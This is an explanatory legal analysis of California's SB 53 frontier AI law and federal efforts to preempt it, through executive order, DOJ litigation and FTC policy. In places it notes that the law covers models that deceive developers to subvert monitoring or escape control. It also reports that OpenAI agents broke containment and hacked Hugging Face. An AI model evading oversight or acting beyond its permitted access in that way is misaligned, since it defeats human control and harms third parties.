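# Federal preemption challenges to California's frontier AI reporting and whistleblower law (SB 53)

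## California's frontier AI law and the insider reports it protects

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, regulates the companies that build frontier AI, the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, making California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law's transparency chapter, in the Business and Professions Code, requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its whistleblower chapter, in the Labor Code, bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report danger or violations.

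The federal executive opposes state laws of this kind. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an administration intent on removing regulation that it sees as a handicap in the AI race with China. The administration's steps so far include an executive order in December 2025 and proposals for legislation in March 2026. For people who work at AI companies, the practical question is whether the federal government can close the state channel through which they report danger, and what would then happen to those who have already used it. SB 53 has a transparency chapter, which requires companies to disclose information, and a whistleblower chapter, which bars them from silencing their staff. A federal statute or a court ruling could override one chapter without affecting the other.

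### How the law came about

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors, to be able to shut a model down completely, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), reprints much of his veto message. Newsom objected that the bill regulated large models regardless of their use, but he wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress failed to act.

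Newsom then commissioned a group of academics and policy experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations and scaled the bill back in early September to meet industry objections. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments removed independent audits, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and ended whistleblower protection for contractors. Companies would also send their assessments of the risks from models they use internally to a state agency in confidence instead of making them public. Anthropic supported the bill, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it.

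The law that survived is mostly about information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's aim as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy, with companies choosing and disclosing their own safety practices and public bodies checking the claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which take effect on January 1, 2027.

### What developers must disclose

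As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) divides companies into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun training, a foundation model (a general-purpose model that users can adapt to many tasks) with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

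Few companies clearly met these tests at the start. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the legal research group LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. By July 2026, SB 53's obligations also applied to Google and Anthropic.

Most of the duties refer to "catastrophic risk," which has a demanding definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

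- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles such risks. The framework covers, among other things, the company's capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, and security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). SB 53 lets the company decide the substance of the framework, but the company must comply with what it publishes. It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

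Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

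Other disclosures go to the state and are not made public. Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

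SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A serious event can therefore fall outside the definition. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the state said the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory safety standards and emergency shutdown powers (Governor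 of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but these recommendations are not law.

The transparency chapter also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Large frontier developers that break the chapter's rules face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty provision does not cover them. Private parties cannot sue over the disclosure duties, according to the National Law Review, but whistleblowers can bring their own cases.

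### What an insider can report, and to whom

The transparency chapter does not require companies to tell the state about every serious danger they notice. LawAI observes that SB 53 leaves it to employees to disclose such dangers. California therefore depends largely on the summaries companies write about themselves and on reports from insiders to learn of dangers before harm occurs.

The whistleblower chapter, Labor Code sections 1107 to 1107.2, protects an insider report on either of two grounds. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of the following:

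- The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated the transparency chapter.

The danger ground does not require that any law was broken, but it excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. Luskin (2025) criticized this exclusion in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, giving the example of atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but harmed people's health.

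Employees may take such a report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them at work, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not make a rule or sign a contract that prevents these disclosures, and may not retaliate against employees for making them. Luskin asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The text points to California's, since it lists federal authorities separately and lets employees use the state Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. It is less clear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority." The list does not include the press or the general public.

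Cal OES is not on the list either. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the office's confidential reporting portal, which is for developers and members of the public. LawAI calls it unusual that one agency collects incident reports from companies while another receives warnings from their staff.

| Who reports | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery |
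| Frontier developer | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Member of the public | Critical safety incident | Cal OES | No deadline |
| Covered employee | Danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the transparency chapter | Attorney General, federal authority, superior, or covered colleague with power to act | No deadline |

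After a call to the hotline, the Attorney General refers the matter to the appropriate government authority. Existing law requires officials to keep the identities of the caller and employer confidential during the initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so LawAI's criticism that the outside channels have no confidentiality requirement is too strong for the hotline. SB 53 also exempts insider reports from public records requests. The Attorney General may still share them with the Legislature, the Governor, state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security. The state has no duty to publish even a count of insider reports until January 1, 2027, when the Attorney General must start producing a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about those the office has reviewed.

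Large frontier developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Someone who files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except where a report accuses one of them. LawAI points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the internal process but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly grounded worry, and whose employer works out who sent it, may therefore have no claim under SB 53.

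An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then meet a much higher standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. While the case is pending, the employee can ask a superior court for a temporary order, such as one stopping a dismissal. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and in deciding whether relief is just, it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order.

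The law's financial provisions are weaker than its procedural ones. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees, but Luskin notes that the chapter does not specify back pay or compensatory and punitive damages. LawAI reads SB 53 as drawing on the remedies already in the Labor Code, including damages, and the text does make its remedies cumulative with those under other state laws. The government's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. Speed and the burden of proof therefore matter more to a whistleblower than the fine.

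### Who counts as a covered employee

These protections apply to covered employees, defined in the Labor Code as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." CalMatters (2025) gave Google and OpenAI as examples of their employers. Most criticism of the whistleblower chapter concerns the Labor Code's definition. Luskin objects that it leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and any employee whose work does not directly address these incidents. The San Francisco Public Press, which traced the late amendments, reported that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry and that the Governor's expert group had recommended protecting them. Contractors also do much of the work that uncovers problems, such as safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

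Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, explained supporters' reasons for the narrower version to the San Francisco Public Press. Gandhi said that wide access to the protections would let more people use them unfairly, and that the sponsors took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously.

Courts will decide how narrowly to read the phrase. LawAI describes a narrow reading that protects only a company's safety team, or even just the members who handle catastrophic risk, and a broad one that protects a substantial share of all staff. The Labor Code supports the broad reading because, unlike the transparency chapter, it counts theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if the theft causes only property loss. Anyone who works on information security could therefore claim to address the risk of such an incident. LawAI thinks that most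 employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. The law does not cover contractors as such, though one who works full time for a single company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are an employee.

California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, already protects employees outside SB 53's definition when they report a violation of law, including a violation of SB 53. But these employees lack SB 53's protection for reporting a danger that involves no violation. For example, an engineer who works on speed and efficiency may conclude that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. If the company has fully followed its published framework, there is no violation to report, and SB 53 does not protect the engineer for warning the Attorney General.

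Section 1107.1 protects covered employees who report a danger before harm occurs, although the San Francisco Public Press listed SB 53 as offering no such protection. Most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but the definition of an incident determines which employees are protected, not what they may report. They may report a danger resulting from a foreseeable risk, which by definition has not happened yet. The law's high damage threshold is a better target for criticism. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the paper that an employee would need a crystal ball to know that a risk would cause so much damage. Her objection is weaker because the employee needs only reasonable cause for the belief. Still, few people can estimate whether a novel failure would hurt 40 people or 60, and a cautious employee may keep quiet.

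### The constitutional terms

A federal challenge to SB 53 has to rest on the federal Constitution or on federal law made under it. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI, makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow them even when state law conflicts. The clause determines which rule prevails when a valid federal rule and a state rule conflict, but it gives Congress no new powers. A challenger therefore has to begin by identifying a valid federal rule. That rule can be a regulation, if the agency that issued it acted within authority Congress gave it.

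Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It is express when Congress writes it into a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices, routes or services. Lawyers in such cases argue mainly about which state laws the statute's wording covers, and about any saving clause, which leaves specified kinds of state law in force.

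Preemption can also be implied, where Congress has not mentioned state law but state and federal law cannot coexist. A state law is preempted if Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for the states, as the Supreme Court held of the registration of foreign nationals. It is also preempted if obeying both laws is impossible. For example, federal law requires makers of generic drugs to copy the brand-name label, so a state cannot penalize them for failing to strengthen its warnings. Finally, a state law is preempted if it obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. This last kind gives judges the most latitude, because they must first decide what Congress's purpose was. In areas that states have traditionally governed, courts usually begin by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace state law.

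The dormant Commerce Clause limits state laws even when Congress has passed no statute on the subject. Courts have long inferred this limit from the Constitution's grant to Congress of the power to regulate commerce among the states. A state law that discriminates against businesses from other states almost always fails. Under the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike usually survives, because a court strikes it down only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Congress can also authorize states to regulate in ways that the doctrine would otherwise forbid.

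The First Amendment, which binds the states through the Fourteenth, protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, so it limits compelled speech, which is speech that the government requires. The Supreme Court relied on it in 1943 to stop schools from forcing children to salute the flag. How strictly a court reviews a requirement depends on the kind of speech. A state that dictates a message on a contested subject must usually show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few rules pass. Courts review commercial disclosures less strictly. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, a state may require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. The outcome can therefore depend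 on whether a court regards a disclosure as a plain fact about a product or as an opinion that the company would prefer not to express.

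## The December 2025 executive order and the Justice Department's task force

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he objected to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and made it federal policy to seek a "minimally burdensome" national framework. California had the most to lose, because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). But Trump did not mention SB 53 in the order, and the only state law he named was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

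### What the order directs

The order consists of instructions to federal officials, most with deadlines. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom reviewed their progress for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) on June 22, 2026, and found that only the Justice Department had acted on time. The table shows the status of the instructions on that date.

| Instruction | Responsible | Deadline | Position on June 22, 2026 |
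|---|---|---|---|
| Create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Attorney General | January 10, 2026 | In place since January 9 |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | Overdue |
| Set AI-related conditions on remaining broadband money | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | Overdue |
| Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after Commerce's list | Waiting for the list |
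| Explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules on AI outputs | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 | Overdue |
| Recommend legislation that preempts conflicting state laws | White House advisers | None | Framework out since March |

Commerce's list matters most to SB 53. At a minimum, it must include state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that may compel developers "to disclose or report information" in violation of the Constitution, particularly the First Amendment. The transparency chapter fits the second description if one accepts the constitutional objection to it. The whistleblower chapter fits poorly because employees choose whether to make reports under it. Commerce could still list that chapter under the looser category of "onerous" laws.

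Trump tied two kinds of federal money to the list. States with listed laws would lose, as far as federal law allows, "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program, which are the funds not needed for building internet networks. Agencies must also consider whether to limit discretionary grants of every kind to states that have no conflicting AI law, or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce such a law while the grant lasts.

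Only California can enforce SB 53's transparency chapter, so if the state promised in such an agreement not to enforce it, developers could ignore the chapter without penalty for the life of the grant. Employees could still sue over retaliation under the whistleblower chapter because they would not be parties to the state's promise.

California would have good grounds to fight such conditions in court. Congress controls federal spending, and in 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Trump could not withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities without authority from Congress. As of mid-June 2026, the Associated Press had found no indication that the White House had withheld money over a state AI law, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

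### Whether the exceptions would shelter SB 53

The order lists a few exceptions to its proposed preemption legislation, but SB 53's disclosure duties and employee protections do not clearly fall within them. The legislation must not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure, a state government's own purchase and use of AI, or "other topics as shall be determined." A separate part of SB 53, which set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, might qualify as computing infrastructure. The disclosure duties and employee protections would be exempt only if the administration included them in the last category.

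A law that fits an exception could still face a lawsuit, because the exceptions limit only what the White House may recommend to Congress. The order places no similar limit on the task force or on the Commerce Department's list.

The White House also said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, the Associated Press reported. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk somewhat resembles a fraud law. But this assurance has no legal force, and the Justice Department later filed against a Minnesota law that protects people from fake sexual images of themselves.

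### Why the order leaves SB 53 in force

A president cannot repeal or suspend a state law by executive order. The Supremacy Clause does not list executive orders among its sources of law, and an order can have legal force only where the Constitution or Congress has given the President power to act. The Supreme Court applied that principle in 1952 when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the nation's steel mills.

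A closer precedent is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). In a memorandum, President George W. Bush had instructed state courts to comply with an international court's judgment about Mexican nationals in American prisons. The Supreme Court held that the memorandum could not override Texas's rules of criminal procedure, even though a treaty obliged the United States to comply with the judgment. Trump's order on AI is not based on a treaty. The statutes he cited concern the Commerce Department's telecommunications work, broadband grants, and unfair or deceptive business practices, and none of them mentions state AI laws.

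The administration can reply that the order directs lawsuits and agency action and does not declare any state law void. Officials must carry it out "consistent with applicable law," and Trump wrote that his administration must work with Congress to create the national standard. This reply is sound, but it means that developers must keep complying with SB 53 until Congress, a court or an agency with the necessary authority displaces it. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) predicted in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* that the attempt to preempt state laws would "face legal hurdles."

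### The Attorney General's memo

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force in a January 9, 2026, memo to all Justice Department employees, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026). The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the administration's policy. The Attorney General or a designee chairs it, and the Associate Attorney General is vice chair. Other members come from the Civil Division and the department's senior offices, including the Office of the Solicitor General, which represents the government in the Supreme Court.

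Bondi took the grounds for suing directly from the order. The task force is to challenge laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, laws that existing federal regulations preempt, and laws that are "otherwise unlawful." The last category is broad enough to include compelled speech claims. Bondi did not name any state or statute.

The order lets the task force challenge any state AI law that the Attorney General judges unlawful, "including, if appropriate," those that Commerce identifies, and Bondi left Commerce's list out of her memo. The department could therefore sue over SB 53 at any time without a list, although the law firm Baker Botts expected Commerce to identify laws first and then refer them to the task force, in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*.

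The Justice Department also has a similarly named but separate group, the Super Intelligence Task Force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026). On December 3, 2026, the department, by then under Attorney General Todd Blanche, announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI (Department of Justice, 2026). Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the Super Intelligence Task Force, encouraged companies to "welcome independent testing." This advice goes further than SB 53, which does not require independent audits.

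### What the United States must show to sue a state

The Justice Department cannot sue over a state law merely because the President disapproves of it. The department would need standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court can remedy, and a cause of action, meaning a legal rule that allows it to bring that kind of claim. Jung wrote that the department "faces greater challenges in cases it brings on its own" than in those where a private company has already sued. The size of that difference depends on the claim.

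Preemption is the easiest claim for the department to bring. A state law that conflicts with federal law injures the United States as a sovereign, and courts regularly hear the department's requests to enjoin such laws. For example, in *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the department defeated most of the state immigration provisions it challenged. In *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Supremacy Clause does not itself create a right to sue, but it recognized that judges have a traditional power to stop officials from enforcing preempted laws. To win, however, the department would have to identify a valid federal rule that conflicts with SB 53, and the policy statement in Trump's order is not one.

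A compelled speech claim is harder for the Justice Department to bring because the rights at stake belong to the developers. In *United States v. Mattson* (1979), the Ninth Circuit held that the federal government could not sue Montana officials to protect the constitutional rights of people in a state institution, because Congress had not authorized the suit. That decision would be a serious obstacle in California. Congress has authorized suits of this kind in some areas, mainly civil rights, and the department reads those statutes broadly. In the department's challenge to Colorado's ban on large-capacity gun magazines, for example, the state argues that the statute the department is using is too narrow, and the department replies that Congress deliberately made it broad, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Enforcing Colo. Magazine Ban Violates Civil Rights*. No obvious statute lets the department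 sue to protect AI companies' speech rights.

It is less clear whether the United States can invoke the dormant Commerce Clause, even though interstate commerce is the first ground in both the order and Bondi's memo. The usual plaintiff is a business burdened by the state law. In *Dennis v. Higgins* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed such plaintiffs to sue under Section 1983, the main federal civil rights statute, but that statute gives the right to sue to citizens and other persons, not to the federal government. California could also argue that the doctrine protects Congress's power over commerce, that Congress can pass a statute if it dislikes a state law, and that the President has no authority to act when Congress has not done so.

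In response, the department would probably rely on *In re Debs* (1895), where the Supreme Court let the government obtain an injunction against a railroad strike that was blocking interstate commerce and the mail. The Court did not require a statute authorizing the suit. The United States also joined several states and pipeline companies in *Maryland v. Louisiana* (1981), where the Court struck down a state tax on natural gas under the Commerce Clause. But the companies paid the tax and the states bought the gas, so the Court had proper plaintiffs whether or not the United States could have sued alone. *Debs* helps the department more, though stopping strikers from blocking trains is very different from striking down a state's disclosure law. A judge could accept the department's argument, but these precedents do not require it.

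Because the department would have to show an injury, the whistleblower chapter would also be harder to challenge than the transparency chapter. The department could argue that publishing frameworks and reporting incidents slows a few companies whose success matters to national security. The whistleblower chapter, by contrast, regulates employment, which states have traditionally done, and does not cover dangers from lawful federal activity. It is hard to see how the United States is injured when a company cannot fire an engineer for warning the federal government.

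The department can avoid much of this difficulty by supporting another plaintiff's case. An intervenor that seeks the same relief as an existing plaintiff generally does not have to prove its own standing, but it still needs a legal basis for joining. The department can also file a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views without making the United States a party. It has used each method once against a state AI law.

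### Colorado: an agreed pause and a repeal

The Colorado case began on April 9, 2026, when xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to block Senate Bill 24-205. The law was due to take effect on June 30. It required companies that use AI systems in important decisions, such as those about jobs and housing, to assess the systems' impact and tell the people affected, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser had both expressed reservations about the law.

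The United States joined on xAI's side on April 24. Its complaint alleged that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The department did not base its case on interstate commerce, likely in part because no statute lets it intervene in commerce cases the way the Civil Rights Act of 1964 does in equal protection cases. That act lets the United States intervene in cases about race, religion, sex or national origin if the Attorney General certifies that they are of general public importance. The equal protection argument would not work against SB 53, because neither of its chapters classifies people by such traits or requires developers to even out results between groups.

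Weiser agreed on the day of the intervention to pause enforcement. Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) granted a joint request from the parties without ruling on whether the law was constitutional. Jung counted this as the task force's first victory and overstated the order by writing that the court "fully blocked enforcement." The pause protected companies from penalties and investigation over any violation up to 14 days after a decision on a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The parties had told the court that legislators might soon replace or amend the law.

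Legislators took up a narrower replacement, and the original law had been repealed by July 13. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new federal proposal still singled out the law after its repeal. The lawsuit was still open on June 1, when Gibson (2026) summarized it in *xAI v. Weiser*, but the repeal has left the court with little to decide.

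The Colorado case therefore provides no ruling that the department could use against California. It does show that a lawsuit can make a state back down sooner when its leaders already have doubts about their law, but Newsom's administration wants stronger frontier AI rules.

### Minnesota: a state that fought back

Minnesota defended its ban on AI "nudification" technology and has so far kept it in force. The technology creates realistic images of a person's intimate body parts that were not in the original picture. xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment. In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest that cited Trump's order, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The department argued that Minnesota's definition of an intimate part was broader than the federal one and would cover a fake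 image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also warned states against "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security." The department could make a similar warning in a filing about almost any state AI law, including SB 53.

The court denied xAI a temporary restraining order against the ban on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge also found that the balance of equities "weighs heavily in favor of the state," Law360 reported in *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI has appealed. Because the decision rested largely on delay and harm, it did not settle the constitutional question.

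The same timing problem would arise in California. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and a developer that has complied with it for most of a year would struggle to persuade a judge that it needs emergency relief. The developer could still win at the end of the case, but the law would probably stay in force until then.

### Why SB 53 has not faced a federal lawsuit

There is no sign that the United States had sued over SB 53, or joined anyone else's suit against it, by early December 2026. It has sued California over other matters. The Progressive State Leaders Committee's *Ongoing court cases and litigation* lists a federal suit in October over the state's voter rolls, and the Justice Department has also announced a permanent injunction against California laws that restricted federal law enforcement. Laws that restrict federal law enforcement affect the federal government's own operations,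 so its injury is easy to show, whereas SB 53 regulates private companies.

Commerce has not officially named SB 53 as a target. In March, S&P Global Market Intelligence described the department's coming list of targeted state laws as a road map for the task force. Commerce missed its deadline, and Jung found the list still unpublished in late June. There is no sign that it has appeared since. Online claims that Commerce issued the list on March 11 and included SB 53 are therefore wrong.

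Officials have not publicly explained why they have not challenged SB 53. When S&P Global Market Intelligence asked about the litigation plans, the department referred it to the January memo. Jung's explanation is that lawsuits can address only one law at a time and are likely to be long and complex, and that the administration appears to have turned to Congress instead.

Another likely reason is that the department has had no private case to join, since no developer is known to have sued over SB 53. xAI is the most obvious candidate to do so, having already sued two other states over their AI laws.

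A challenge to SB 53 could also arise in a lawsuit brought by California. On November 15, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). If the state relies on SB 53 in that case, OpenAI can argue in its defense that federal law or the Constitution overrides the statute. The Justice Department could then file a statement of interest supporting OpenAI without having to show its own standing or cause of action. An employer could raise the same kind of defense against an employee who sues for retaliation under the whistleblower chapter.

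## Whether existing federal law already overrides the California law

A developer or the Justice Department could argue that federal law already overrides SB 53. No federal statute expressly bars state rules on frontier AI, so the argument would have to be for implied preemption. It has three premises:

1. Congress has passed a statute on the subject, or an agency has issued a valid regulation under one.
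2. The federal rule occupies the whole field, makes it impossible to obey both laws, or has a purpose that the state law obstructs.
3. The federal rule reaches what SB 53 regulates, namely safety disclosures, incident reports and the treatment of employees.

### The missing federal statute

The first premise is the hardest to establish. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), a mining company, supported by the first Trump administration, argued that federal nuclear law overrode Virginia's ban on uranium mining. The company lost because Congress had given federal regulators power over processing uranium ore but not over mining it on private land. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "some brooding federal interest" should never be enough to defeat a state law.

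Only two other justices joined Gorsuch's opinion, but a majority took the same position in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020). Kansas had convicted three men who used other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms when they took jobs. The men argued that the prosecutions interfered with federal control over the employment of unauthorized immigrants. The Court replied that federal officials' enforcement priorities do not override state law, and that any federal right or restriction that does must come from the Constitution or a valid statute. The "minimally burdensome" policy in Executive Order 14365 is a priority of this kind.

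Congress has legislated on AI mainly to fund and coordinate research. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 comes closest to a general AI statute. It required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary risk management framework, but it imposed no safety duties on developers. It is therefore hard to argue that Congress has occupied the field.

A challenger could instead argue that SB 53 obstructs the 2020 act's purpose of securing American leadership in AI research. But if a purpose that broad were enough, the act would override almost any state law that costs AI companies money, including a tax. Congress also listed leadership in "trustworthy" AI among the act's goals, and California can argue that SB 53 serves that goal.

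The whistleblower chapter is even harder to preempt. States have traditionally regulated employment, and the Supreme Court has let a nuclear worker's state-law claim proceed even though the federal government heavily regulates nuclear safety.

### Where a developer might be unable to obey both laws

Federal secrecy law could conflict with SB 53 in a few cases. Under the Atomic Energy Act, for example, information about nuclear weapon design can be secret from the moment someone produces it, even at a private company. A developer that tests whether its model could help build such a weapon might generate secret information.

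SB 53 mostly solves this problem by letting developers redact published documents to comply with federal law. But the redaction clause refers only to documents that a developer "publishes," not to the incident reports and internal-use summaries that developers send to Cal OES in confidence. If a developer could not write one of those reports or summaries without including secret information, federal law would override the state duty to that extent.

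Few incident reports should raise the problem, because SB 53 requires them to include only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model.

Secrecy law also limits what employees can report. An engineer who gave classified information to California's Attorney General could be committing a federal crime, and the state cannot shield the engineer from prosecution. The engineer could still report to a federal official with the right clearance, because SB 53 also protects reports to a federal authority.

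### The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy

A valid federal regulation can override state law, so EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, overstates the limits on agencies when it contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The FTC has come closest to arguing that existing federal law overrides SB 53. On July 1, 2026, almost four months late, it released a proposed version of the policy statement that Trump had ordered, Tech Policy Press reported. The statement relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC reasoned that AI companies lead customers to expect accurate answers that serve the customers' own aims, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers its model toward some other aim, such as an ideological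 one. Under that reasoning, a state law that required such steering would conflict with Section 5.

The FTC gave Colorado's AI law as its example and said that a law of this kind is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." Both commissioners voted to seek public comment. There is no sign that they had adopted a final version by early December.

The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia, including California's Rob Bonta, filed a joint objection through the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026). They pointed out that the FTC concedes that the FTC Act "does not expressly preempt state law," and they argued that only Congress or the courts can declare a state law preempted. The second argument is overstated, because under *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), which they cite, an agency can preempt state law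 when it acts within the authority Congress has delegated.

A stronger objection is that a policy statement is not a regulation. It tells companies how the FTC plans to enforce the law, and courts do not have to accept the agency's view of preemption. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, in the preamble to a regulation, that state lawsuits over drug labels obstructed federal law.

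Even a binding rule like this would barely affect SB 53, which does not regulate what models say. The closest SB 53 comes to a conflict is in requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A framework might commit a company to making its model refuse questions about biological weapons, and the FTC could call that steering. But the company chooses that commitment, and SB 53 requires it to publish the framework, so any steering would be disclosed.

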